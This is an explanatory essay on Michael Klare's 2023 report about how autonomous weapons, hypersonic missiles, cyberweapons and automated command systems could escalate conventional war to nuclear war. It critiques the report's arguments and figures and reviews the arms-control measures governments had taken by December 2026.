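# Michael Klare's 2023 report on emerging military technologies and nuclear instability

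## How the report came to be written, 2018 to 2023

*Assessing the Dangers*, by Michael Klare, is a report on how new non-nuclear military technologies could turn a war between great powers into a nuclear one. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published it on 7 February 2023. It is about sixty pages long, excluding endnotes. Klare calls it a primer and wrote it for policymakers, journalists, educators and the general public. He covers four technologies: autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated command systems. He chose them because they seemed closest to use in combat and because each might weaken human control or push a frightened government into firing its nuclear weapons early.

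Klare was professor of peace and world security studies at five neighbouring institutions in Massachusetts, including Amherst and Smith, from 1985 to 2018, and then became a senior visiting fellow at the association. Of his fifteen books, the latest before the report was about how the Pentagon sees climate change. For the report, he read what armed forces publish about their own plans. The endnotes mostly cite budget requests, congressional research papers, speeches, defence journalism and academic essays. The report's case rests on argument and other people's evidence, as Klare ran no war games and built no models.

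Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, had the idea for the magazine series behind the report. Shannon Bugos, a policy analyst there, advised on recent developments and wrote the glossary. Klare thanks two funders, the Samuel Rubin Foundation and the London think tank European Leadership Network. Bugos writes in a companion report, *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023), that the German Foreign Office funded the network's project. Klare's last chapter presents the same ministry's arms-control conferences as a model, but he had already praised them in print in December 2020, before the association's part of the project began.

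### Six articles in two years

Each of the report's six chapters reworks an article Klare had written for *Arms Control Today*, the association's journal. The first article, in December 2018, was a general survey. The second, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019), appeared in March 2019 and began with Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that the US Navy had launched in 2016 to look for submarines. In it, Klare mostly asked whether a machine could obey the rules that protect civilians, such as whether a robot could tell a fighter's pickup truck from a farmer's. He mentioned nuclear war only in passing. In a letter the next month, *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), a reader complained that he had left out the enormous strategic risks of putting AI in command.

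By June 2019 nuclear war had become central to Klare's work. *An 'Arms Race in Speed'* (Klare, 2019) examined hypersonic missiles and how little time they leave a government to identify an incoming attack. *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* (Klare, 2019), published that November, was prompted by the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which listed a cyberattack on the American nuclear command network as something that might justify a nuclear response.

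The fifth article, *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020), took up what the letter-writer had missed, but it had two more immediate prompts. One was a budget request that included $7 billion for rebuilding that command network. The other was a commentary by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin on the website War on the Rocks, which suggested that the United States might need an AI system able to detect an attack and direct the response by itself. Klare treated such a system as the extreme form of what the Pentagon was already pursuing. The last article, *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), proposed ways to address the dangers described in the earlier articles.

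The subject narrowed as the series went on. By December 2020 Klare was objecting that diplomats had concentrated on civilians, critical infrastructure and the reliability of military AI, and that this work did not address the risk of nuclear escalation. The report includes both the earlier and the later material, which is probably why its second chapter, still largely about the laws of war, seems slightly out of place in a book about nuclear stability.

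### The general's answer

The preface opens at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University in September 2019, where Klare heard Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan speak for half an hour on the benefits of military AI. Shanahan then directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. Afterward, Klare asked him whether he had any doubts about using AI in nuclear command and control. Shanahan replied that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, but he called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause". He said the technology was immature and the military would need a lot of time to test it.

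Klare says the exchange took place as he was starting work on the report, although three of the six source articles were already out. In it he saw a pattern of official enthusiasm with official anxiety just below the surface. He found the same pattern in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress and the White House. Most of its 756 pages are about getting the armed forces ready for AI by 2025. Klare counted four pages on how to keep AI weapons from causing an unintended escalation.

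Shanahan's answer is good evidence that senior officers had doubts, but weaker evidence that they meant to keep AI out of nuclear command for good, because an objection that a technology is immature no longer applies once it matures. At the same conference, he was blunter about Lowther and McGiffin's suggestion that the United States needed an automated launch system, saying "No. We do not." Klare had already reported this remark in 2020.

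Klare's stated aim was to make the debate over these weapons more balanced. In a statement that the news site Common Dreams carried on publication, he complained that the press and Congress had paid much attention to the weapons' supposed benefits and far less to their risks. He does not deny that some of them may be militarily useful, but he presents the case for them mainly as the view he is answering. The report is therefore better read as a counterweight to official optimism than as a full assessment of risks and benefits.

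### Stability, escalation and the firebreak

Much of the report's vocabulary comes from the Cold War. A state that could lose its whole nuclear arsenal in one surprise attack would have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis, and its enemy, knowing this, would have a reason to fire even sooner. Nuclear powers try to avoid this danger with second-strike forces, which are weapons meant to survive a first strike and retaliate, such as those on submarines and mobile launchers. As Bugos notes, these forces are valuable because they are hard to find. Anything that makes them easier to find revives the incentive to fire first, even if nobody intends to attack them.

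Klare admits that no definition of strategic stability is generally accepted. In his main text he uses the usual one, under which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. Following Christopher Chyba, a Princeton professor of astrophysics and international affairs, he adds that this should hold even while the two sides are fighting each other with conventional weapons. This demanding standard matters here because every scenario in the report begins with such a fight or the approach of one.

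The glossary defines strategic stability more widely, as crisis stability, which is roughly the idea just described, together with arms race stability, in which neither of two adversaries has an incentive to build up its strategic nuclear forces. A weapon can improve one kind of stability and harm the other. Klare explained in 2019 that Russia developed Avangard, a nuclear-armed hypersonic glider, because it feared that American missile defences might one day weaken its ability to retaliate. If Avangard makes Russia more confident in its second strike, it may make a crisis more stable, but it also gives the United States a reason to build something in response. It might therefore count as stabilising under the first definition, though probably not under the glossary's. In most of his argument Klare uses stability in the first sense, and treats arms racing as the reason governments field new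 weapons before they understand them.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders from a leader to the launch crews. Satellites and radars watch for missiles, and computers sort what they detect. A president or prime minister receives the result and weighs the possible replies. The order then travels to the launch sites, which pass targeting data to the weapons. The American system allowed as much as thirty minutes for all this against intercontinental missiles. Every link depends on computers, and Klare argues that no network built from so many parts of different ages can be completely safe from intrusion. Conventional forces use many of the same links, and much of his later argument depends on this overlap.

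Klare worries more about inadvertent escalation than about a leader who deliberately chooses nuclear war. Escalation is inadvertent when someone's action moves a conflict towards nuclear war without their intending it. Acton (2020) warned in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation*, one of the essays on which Klare relies, that cyber operations make it more likely that a conventional war will end this way. Klare had given a simple example in 2019. A pack of unmanned vessels hunts an enemy submarine as part of an ordinary naval campaign. The submarine carries nuclear missiles, and its captain, thinking that a first strike has begun, launches them before he loses them. Klare often mentions accidental and inadvertent escalation together, although an accident such as a false alarm is different because nobody has attacked anything.

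Strategists call the barrier between conventional and nuclear war a firebreak, after the strip of land that foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading. Treaties are part of this barrier. In December 2020 Klare named the hotline agreement of 1963, the limits on nuclear arsenals that began in 1972, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Habits and technical differences are also part of it. For most of the Cold War an analyst could tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one fairly easily, but Klare thinks this is becoming much harder.

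### What Klare changed for 2023

The sixth chapter shows most clearly how much had changed since the articles were first published. The United States and Russia had begun discussing strategic stability in Helsinki in September 2017, but Moscow had cancelled the next round, and later meetings had produced nothing concrete. In the December 2020 version, Klare was still hopeful about the talks because Joe Biden was about to take office, and Klare expected Biden's administration to be friendlier to arms control.

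He was right for a while, as talks resumed and the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on 30 September 2021 to set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The group, which would presumably have covered the technologies in the report, never met. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Biden suspended the dialogue. By the time the report appeared, both governments had said they were willing to resume talks, but neither had made plans to do so.

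Klare revised the chapter throughout to cover the war in Ukraine, adding the Turkish and Iranian armed drones that the two sides were using, Russia's Kinzhal hypersonic missiles and its suspected cyberattacks. He concluded that other countries would now be more likely to use such weapons and harder to persuade to limit them. He conceded in the first chapter that Russia's hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons had arguably achieved little. This weakens the case made by enthusiasts for these weapons more than it weakens his own argument, which depends on what a nuclear-armed government might believe when such weapons strike its radars and command posts. Russia's use of them against Ukraine does not test that argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

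Some of the smaller edits are just as revealing. In 2020 Klare wrote that none of the major powers would deliberately choose to start a nuclear exchange. In 2023 he wrote that none of them was "likely" to start one with a principal adversary, and he added a sentence nearby about Vladimir Putin's implied threat to use nuclear weapons if Ukraine attacked the regions that Russia claimed. He also reordered his proposals so that steps a government can take alone or with friends come before official stability talks. From the end of the article he cut a sentence conceding that only a relaxation of tension between the great powers would make it possible to deal with the full range of nuclear dangers. By 2023 such a relaxation looked further off than it had in 2020. He left the paragraph on binding treaties almost unchanged.

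The treaties that helped maintain the firebreak were also in trouble. In August 2019, two months after the hypersonics article appeared, the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, which had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire in 2021. Washington and Moscow extended it by five years, to February 2026, but in early 2023 no replacement was in preparation.

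For fiscal year 2023 the Pentagon asked Congress for $4.7 billion for hypersonic weapons, $3.0 billion for unmanned air and sea vehicles, $11.1 billion for cybersecurity operations and $1.1 billion for what it called core AI research, a total of just under $20 billion. The cybersecurity figure is the least informative because it includes the defence of the Pentagon's own networks. The request for hypersonic weapons had been $2.6 billion in fiscal 2020, so if the two figures cover the same programmes, it grew by four-fifths in three years. Spending on automated command systems is the hardest to estimate of the four technologies. Klare found that most of it did not appear in the Defense Department's budget documents, and that the Navy kept the cost of its share secret.

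## The report's argument: four ways a conventional war could turn nuclear

Klare's four routes to nuclear war follow the same sequence. During a conventional war, one side uses non-nuclear weapons against a target that matters to the other side's nuclear forces, or seems to. The government under attack has minutes to work out what is happening, and much of its information is missing or wrong. It concludes that a nuclear strike is coming and fires its own nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them otherwise.

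The sequence can start by mistake because of what James Acton, a security analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, calls entanglement. To save money and trouble, the major powers use many of the same radars, satellites and communication links for their nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker who wants to disable only an enemy's air defences may therefore also disable its nuclear warning system. Klare adds that American, Russian and Chinese doctrine all favour hitting radars, missile batteries and command centres at the start of a war, so the most entangled targets are likely to be among the first hit.

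The last step in the sequence is the weakest, because a government has this reason to launch only if it thinks waiting would leave it unable to retaliate. A government with missile submarines safely at sea can wait out a confusing attack and retaliate later, provided it can still get an order to them. The argument is therefore most convincing where second-strike forces are few or easy to find, or where the attack hits the command network. Klare does not estimate the probability of any step.

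### Autonomous weapons

Few weapons in service can yet choose and attack targets entirely on their own. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles a set area for hours looking for radars to destroy, comes close. Klare expects machines to take over more of the decision to attack as the major powers compete, and he sees two nuclear dangers in this.

Swarms of drones that coordinate their own movements could hunt for second-strike forces such as missile submarines and mobile launchers. A government that merely suspects its rival can find these forces may keep its nuclear weapons on higher alert, which leaves less room for error in a crisis.

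The other danger comes from drones that lose contact with their controllers. The US Navy and Air Force are testing uncrewed ships and aircraft that are meant to carry missiles and strike valuable targets, including command centres deep in enemy territory. If the radio link fails and the software determines that the conditions for an attack are met, the drone may fire. The enemy cannot know that the drone fired without an officer's order, and may retaliate heavily.

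On swarms, Klare refers readers to Chyba's *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020). Chyba judges a technology by how fast it advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and how directly it affects decisions in a crisis. He allows that new technologies may strengthen stability as well as threaten it, but Klare discusses only the threat. Klare also doesn't ask whether a swarm could find a submarine in the open ocean, which depends more on sensors and endurance than on AI. In the April 2021 exercise off San Diego that opens his chapter, uncrewed craft looked for simulated surface warships, which are much easier to find than submarines, and passed their positions to crewed ships.

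Klare discusses nuclear escalation in two paragraphs and a few scattered sentences of this twelve-page chapter. More than half of the chapter describes weapons programmes and the competition behind them, and the last few pages are mostly about the laws of war and attempts to regulate the weapons. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians. Klare describes proportionality as using no more force than the objective needs, although the usual legal test is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. He also asks who would be accountable for a crime if no human ordered the attack. These problems are serious, but solving them would do little for nuclear stability, because a drone that obeyed all these rules could still sink a missile submarine, which is a lawful target in war.

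### Hypersonic missiles

Speed alone does not set hypersonic weapons apart, because intercontinental ballistic missiles also fly much faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides up on a rocket, separates from it and then descends unpowered through the upper atmosphere, turning as it glides. A hypersonic cruise missile stays in the atmosphere throughout its flight and uses an air-breathing engine called a scramjet. Its range is shorter because it has to carry its fuel.

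The United States wants these weapons mainly for a regional war fought without nuclear weapons. A salvo in the first hours would destroy the radars and missile batteries that keep American forces away from places such as Taiwan or the Baltic, and aircraft and ships would follow. Russia and China want some of theirs for similar uses, but both also want warheads that can dodge American missile defences. Russia built Avangard for this purpose. Since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, both countries have worried that after a first strike they would have too few missiles left to get through those defences.

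The American programme is conventional, but the Russian and Chinese ones are mixed, which leads to warhead ambiguity. A government that detects an incoming missile may not be able to tell whether the warhead is nuclear, and Klare fears that it will assume so. Congress similarly worried that Russia or China might mistake American gliders launched on intercontinental missiles for nuclear weapons. It barred funding for them, which helped push the Pentagon towards medium-range weapons.

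Gliders do not always make this problem worse. According to the summary of *Silver Bullet?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2013), Acton's study of American plans for fast, long-range conventional strikes, boost-glide weapons would tend to reduce warhead ambiguity because they do not follow a ballistic path. An enemy could in principle distinguish them from familiar nuclear missiles. That reasoning worked while no country had put a nuclear warhead on a glider, but Russia has since done so with Avangard. China's DF-17 glider was in service by May 2025 and is thought to be nuclear-capable, according to *Mach beyond the technical edge of hypersonic missiles* (European Security & Defence, 2025), while the US Army was still waiting for its own glider. That advantage now holds best for a country watching American launches, because the known American gliders are all conventional.

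Target ambiguity would remain even if the defender knew every warhead was conventional, because the purpose of the attack could still be unclear. If missiles hit a command centre that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, its owner may mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Klare thinks the risk is even greater with mobile missiles that can carry either type of warhead. American commanders would want to destroy them early because they threaten bases and ships, but Russia or China may count the same launchers as part of its nuclear deterrent. This argument seems to be the strongest in the chapter, since it depends on what the missile hits and hardly at all on its speed.

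### Can a glider cover 2,000 miles in five minutes?

Klare also writes that a defender might have as little as five minutes to assess an attack, the time he says a glide vehicle needs to travel 2,000 miles. This is wrong as stated. To cover that distance, about 3,200 kilometres, in five minutes, the glider would have to average 10.7 kilometres per second. That is faster than a satellite in low orbit, which moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and close to the 11.2 needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

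The table takes the speed of sound as 300 metres per second, which is roughly right for the altitudes at which gliders fly.

| Speed | Time to cover 2,000 miles | Distance covered in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 5 (1.5 km/s) | 36 minutes | 280 miles |
| Mach 10 (3 km/s) | 18 minutes | 560 miles |
| Mach 20 (6 km/s) | 9 minutes | 1,120 miles |

Of the weapons listed in the report, only Avangard reaches Mach 20, and it is carried by an intercontinental missile. The DF-17 has a range of up to 2,500 kilometres and flies at Mach 5 to Mach 10. Klare cites seven pages of *Silver Bullet?* for the five-minute figure, but the figure is wrong whatever the source says.

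Even nine minutes is a little too short, because a glider slows down as it flies. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, the physicists Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a weapon based on the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. They took about 6 kilometres per second as a typical starting speed for an intercontinental glider and found that drag would halve that speed after 6,000 kilometres. At their assumed lift-to-drag ratio, such a glider would take close to ten minutes to fly 2,000 miles, not counting the rocket's climb.

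A ballistic missile fired the same distance along the most energy-efficient arc takes about sixteen minutes. A glider with the DF-17's speed would take longer. One that started at Mach 20 would take less time, but it would need a bigger rocket, so the comparison is hardly fair. Tracy and Wright compared both kinds of weapon on the same rocket and found that, over intercontinental distances, the glider arrives later than a ballistic missile flown on a flattened, or depressed, path. They also found that existing early-warning satellites could detect the glider for most of its flight, because air friction heats its surface to thousands of degrees.

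Some of Klare's argument about time is sound. Elsewhere in the chapter he gives ten minutes or less between launch and impact in a regional war, which is reasonable for missiles based close to their targets. But a short-range ballistic missile arrives just as quickly, so the danger in that case depends more on where governments put their missiles than on hypersonic flight. Gliders also fly so low that the Earth's curve blocks them from ground radar until late in their flight, which matters a good deal to a country without reliable warning satellites.

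Klare's conclusion about pressure on decision-makers is sounder than the number he gives for it, because a glider's path is hard to predict. Once a defender has tracked a ballistic missile for a short while, it can work out where the missile will land. *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021), a Defense News opinion piece in favour of the weapons, explains that a glider can turn sideways, so the defender has to follow it all the way. A government might thus have fifteen minutes' warning that something was coming but only a few minutes' warning of what it was going to hit. That worsens target ambiguity and what Klare's glossary calls destination ambiguity, in which a country wrongly believes that a missile is heading for its own territory.

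### Cyberattacks

Klare considers the early use of cyberweapons against shared command networks to be possibly the most dangerous of the four paths. Both sides would want to strike first, because whoever loses the ability to see the battlefield and give orders is likely to lose the battle. James Miller and Richard Fontaine, two American defence analysts whom he quotes, wrote in 2017 that the two sides would have "overwhelming incentives to go early". Satellites can't detect a cyberattack as they can a missile launch, and the victim may not know for some time who did it or what else the intruder has touched. Suddenly able to see less of what is happening, the victim might take the attack as preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces.

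Spying on an enemy's network can look like an attack on it. An intruder has to break into the network to learn how it operates, and could often use the same access to destroy it. An owner who finds the intrusion during a crisis has no good way to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to destroy.

Malware might do harm even if nobody activates it. If a government learns that somebody has tampered with its command system, it may stop trusting its own deterrent. Klare argues that the government might then misread confusing signals, fear the worst and fire early. But a government that doubts its warning system might just as well disbelieve an alarm. The greater danger is probably a leader who trusts the alarm but doubts that a later order to retaliate would get through.

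Attacks on civilian infrastructure could also lead to nuclear war. A Russian attack on the American power grid might bring an American attack on Russian energy and banking, and each reply might be harsher than the last until one side bombed a military target. This could happen without any misunderstanding, since every step may be deliberate even though nobody wants the final result. It is also the slowest route, which gives governments more chances to stop. Finally, Klare briefly mentions that a terrorist group or a proxy state could make a warning system show missiles that do not exist.

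American policy has come to link cyberattacks and nuclear weapons more openly. In Klare's summary, the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review limited the role of American nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear attack and blunting a massive conventional one. The Trump administration's 2018 review added "non-nuclear strategic attacks", which could include attacks on NC3. Klare takes this to mean that a Russian cyberattack on the network would be enough to justify a nuclear response. The review does not commit a president to one, and was meant to deter such attacks by leaving the possibility open.

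The threat covers intrusions that may already be happening. Officials assume that the major powers constantly probe one another's nuclear networks, and if they do, it is hard to say which intrusion would trigger the threatened response. Later in 2018, the White House also authorized military commanders to carry out some offensive cyber operations without seeking approval each time. The Biden administration kept that policy but required a White House review of large operations. In operations not subject to that review, an officer seeking a conventional advantage could take a step with nuclear consequences.

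### Automated command

Klare's fourth technology is computers that sort data for the defender's commanders and suggest what to do. Armed forces will want them if missiles and cyberattacks leave commanders with too much data and too little time. Klare fears that the computers will make commanders more likely to misread the situation.

The main American project is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network intended to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services. Its software would combine sensor data, identify targets and give commanders a list of possible responses. In a September 2020 test, AI-powered processors interpreted data on a mock cruise missile, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire at it. Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, said of responding at this speed, "Machine-to-machine, it's easy; human-to-human, impossible."

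JADC2 is meant mostly for conventional war, but the Pentagon has never planned to keep it entirely separate from the nuclear command system, NC3. Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that NC3 would "operate in significant elements of JADC2", although some nuclear parts would stay separate. Adm. Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that the two systems had to overlap to a great extent. Klare infers that data from a conventional battle could automatically feed into the assessment of the nuclear threat and raise the alert level.

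The Pentagon has since renamed the project Combined JADC2 to reflect the inclusion of allies. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that a first working version was ready. As of late 2026, both the network and the modernisation of NC3 are unfinished.

Since Soviet times, Russia has had a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". Soviet leaders had it built because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and received no signal from Moscow, it would alert launch officers, who already had authority to retaliate. Russian media report that it still operates and uses some form of AI. Klare treats Perimeter as a forerunner of the automation he fears, but it left the last step to people. It may also have made a hasty launch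 less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less need to fire on an uncertain warning.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin wanted to go further in their 2019 commentary. They argued that new weapons were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that the existing American system might be too slow for a president to respond. They proposed an AI system that would apply responses people had decided on in advance. They thought this would strengthen deterrence, since an enemy could no longer hope to win by striking before the United States could decide how to respond.

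The proposal faces objections besides Shanahan's flat refusal. It assumes a shortage of time to respond, but if Tracy and Wright are right, gliders do not create one over intercontinental distances. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast do leave very little time, but that was true in the Cold War too. The United States also keeps its own submarines at sea so that it does not have to respond within minutes. It needs a way to send them an order after an attack, not a machine that gives the order.

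Klare himself doubts the machine's judgement. Software learns from examples, and there are none of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, or of the signs that would come before a surprise attack. Engineers can use war games instead, but nobody knows whether leaders would behave as the players do. Skilled opponents can also fool such systems with false data. Keeping a person in charge only partly solves these problems, because people under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. Klare concedes that no Pentagon plan resembles the rogue computers in films, but he worries that a president may keep the final decision while machines describe the attack and narrow down the possible responses.

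Klare's main example is Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a computer reported an American missile attack. Petrov waited, then told his superiors that he thought it was an error, and he was right. Klare overstates the contrast when he says machines are incapable of such doubt, because engineers can program a system to report low confidence or to wait for a second sensor. They would find it much harder to program the judgment Petrov made from outside the data about whether an attack was plausible at that moment. The incident also shows a person resisting automation bias, although one case doesn't show how often people would.

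The worst case involves automated systems on both sides. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls it a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost about a tenth of its value within minutes. In a flash war, one country's software misidentifies an exercise or a troop movement as preparation for an attack and orders precautions. The other country's software detects the precautions and does the same, and the alert level rises faster than anyone can investigate the cause. Unlike the trading programs, which could buy and sell by themselves, the nuclear systems now planned leave the launch decision to people. But those people would have to decide late, with both arsenals already on alert and computer warnings that the enemy had moved first.

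## The report's arms-control proposals and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

Klare proposes a "framework strategy", a set of separate measures that would each make unintended escalation less likely. Governments would begin with the easy ones and work up to binding treaties. He does not believe that one treaty could deal with all four technologies. Inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles and bombers, and states have not agreed on what makes a cyberweapon offensive. In early 2023, American, Russian and Chinese officials were also barely talking to one another about nuclear matters.

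This order makes political sense, but it puts the measures that would do most for strategic stability last. A government could hold hearings, send experts to conferences and publish ethical guidelines while keeping its malware in a rival's command network.

### Five steps, from hearings to treaties

Klare's first step is to raise awareness. He wants Congress to hold hearings on the dangers of the new weapons. He praises the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, for bringing together states willing to consider a treaty on autonomous weapons. But the campaign is mainly about protecting civilians, so he prefers the German Foreign Ministry's conferences of 2019 to 2021, which covered all the technologies. After the 2020 conference, the foreign ministers of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and the Czech Republic, countries with no nuclear weapons of their own,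 issued a joint warning.

Klare next proposes unofficial talks. In Track 2 talks, experts from rival states meet without officials. Track 1.5 talks add former officials and others with government ties, so proposals are more likely to reach someone who can act on them. Klare's model is Pugwash, an organisation that has brought scientists from rival countries together since the Cold War. It held a workshop on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in December 2019, with several dozen participants, and another on cyberwarfare a month later.

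The third step is action that a government takes alone or with like-minded states, in the hope that rivals will follow. Klare's examples include:

- separating nuclear from conventional command systems;
- requiring senior officials to approve any cyber operation that might cause escalation;
- giving rivals some signal that a hypersonic missile carries a conventional warhead.

Klare leaves the last idea underdeveloped. He doesn't say what the signal would be or why a government under attack would believe it. An enemy planning a nuclear strike would also have reason to send the same signal. Peacetime arrangements, such as keeping nuclear and conventional missiles at different bases and letting the other side verify this, would be more credible.

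Klare also counts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, as a unilateral step. (There are five principles, not six as he writes.) He thinks the June 2022 plan for putting them into practice mostly just repeated them.

The fourth step is official strategic stability talks. These would first let each government learn which weapons the others fear and why. Diplomats, officers and technical experts could then write a shared glossary and test verification methods on a small scale. Klare wants the United States to hold such talks with both China and Russia.

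Klare's fifth step is to negotiate agreements, starting with non-binding ones. He suggests that the nuclear powers could jointly promise not to launch cyberattacks on one another's NC3, and that states could adopt a code of conduct for military AI. Among binding agreements, he gives priority to a ban on attacking NC3 with cyberweapons or missiles. He also wants strict limits on decision-support systems so that humans keep ultimate control. He asks for "measures aimed at preventing" drone swarm attacks on missile submarines and mobile launchers, but doesn't name any specific measures.

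For hypersonic weapons, Klare suggests a moratorium on flight tests, a ban on ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, or a cap on deployed numbers. The case for a moratorium is that most of the technology is unproven and a pause would give diplomats time. But a pause would have come late by 2023, when, according to the report's tables, Russia had deployed three hypersonic weapons and the United States none. Halting tests then would have kept the United States in second or third place. Klare accepts that a moratorium may be unachievable, but doesn't discuss this reason for the United States to refuse one.

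### Could anyone enforce a promise not to hack?

The cyber pledge is probably the most valuable measure on the list. In a version that experts at the Carnegie Endowment had outlined, the United States and China would agree not to spy inside each other's core NC3 networks, plant malware there for later use, or attack them in a crisis. The usual objection is that nobody could verify the pledge, because no government will open its most secret network to foreign inspectors.

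Klare relies on James Acton's reply that such an agreement could be enforceable even if it were not verifiable in the usual sense. Each state would presumably scan its own networks constantly, so a government tempted to cheat would have to consider that its victim might find the intrusion and "respond in kind".

That is a reasonable answer for peacetime, when both governments have something to lose and time to investigate. But the victim has to find the intrusion and work out who was responsible, which can take months. Retaliating in kind also means breaking into the other side's nuclear command network, which recreates the danger the pledge was meant to remove. The threat of retaliation would be even weaker in a war, when one side may think a cyberattack will decide the outcome. The pledge would therefore do more to reduce routine spying and malware than to prevent an attack in the first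 hours of a war. That would still be worthwhile, because governments would find fewer intrusions in a crisis.

### Two documents missing from the report

The Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review on 27 October 2022, more than three months before Klare's report appeared. In it, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Klare cites only the reviews of 2010 and 2018. His endnotes cite a congressional research paper updated in mid-December, so he had time to include the newer review.

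Because of this omission, a reader would think that American leaders had yet to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Klare passes on a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that they do so, but the United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similar commitment in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the cyber chapter, Klare describes the Trump administration's threat of nuclear retaliation but not the softer version that replaced it in Biden's review, in which nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

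The report also omits the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023, and quotes the 2012 version as current policy. Klare was still updating the text that month, since he mentions Russia's deployment of the Tsirkon missile in January, but the revision was easy to miss because it came out only thirteen days before publication. The revision changes little in his argument. It added references to the Pentagon's AI principles and kept the sentence he quotes, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the 2012 version, it does not require a person to approve each attack.

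### Bugos's tool kit, May 2023

Bugos does mention the new directive in the association's companion report, published three months later. She based her proposals on five online workshops held under a rule against attributing remarks. Each had 12 to 20 participants, including former officials, diplomats and technical experts. She covers anti-satellite weapons, which Klare leaves out, and is more willing to accept that new technology might help stability, for example by improving early warning.

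Her tool kit sorts measures by how long they would take. She thinks hotlines, shared definitions, norms, unilateral declarations and confidence-building measures are achievable within five years, while formal agreements would take ten years or more. Hotlines came up as a top priority for every technology, although she notes that a hotline works only if the other side answers. Many participants doubted that states would respect norms in wartime. Others thought norms were useful because they make it easier to say when a government has misbehaved.

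Bugos is usually more specific than Klare. Where he wants a signal that a missile is conventional, she proposes that American and Russian officers exchange lists of which hypersonic weapons are nuclear, conventional or capable of both. She suggests that the United States run its old and new NC3 systems side by side until the new one has proved reliable, or build a small separate network used only to support retaliation. She also suggests that Russia explain the conditions under which its "dead hand" system would act, and that China open a nuclear risk reduction centre linked to the American and Russian centres, which those two governments use to notify each other of missile launches.

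Bugos also goes further on nuclear policy, suggesting that the United States could give up the option of launching on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, and reduce or scrap its silo-based missiles. These changes directly address the weakest step in Klare's sequence, because a government with no plan to fire quickly has less reason to act on a confusing alarm. She calls them effective but more remote.

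Her best evidence that unilateral steps can spread is the United States' promise in April 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites. Seven other countries soon made the same promise, and in December more than 150 voted for a UN resolution calling on all countries to do so. But none of the seven had ever tested such a missile, and China, Russia and India, which had, did not make the promise.

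### What governments had done by December 2026

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Promised by the United States, Britain and France; affirmed by the United States and China; no binding agreement |
| Limits on decision-support systems | Partial, in American policy only |
| Strategic stability talks | Tried with China, then broken off; Russia refused an American offer |
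| Pledge not to hack NC3 | No agreement |
| Separate command systems | American policy favours more integration |
| Signals that a missile is conventional | No agreed system |
| Hypersonic test moratorium or cap | None; the treaty limit that covered Avangard has expired |
| Protection of second-strike forces from swarms | No agreement |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | States have agreed to start drafting |

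The proposal for human control of nuclear weapons made the most progress, though unevenly. In February 2023 the United States published guidelines for military AI that, Bugos reports, called for human control over nuclear weapons use. The final version, issued that November as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, omitted that clause. More than fifty states eventually endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China did not.

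Biden and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement with the United States, but it was narrower than the American promise of 2022, which also covers the actions that inform a president's decision. The Lima statement would therefore allow the automation that worries Klare most, in which machines frame the president's choice.

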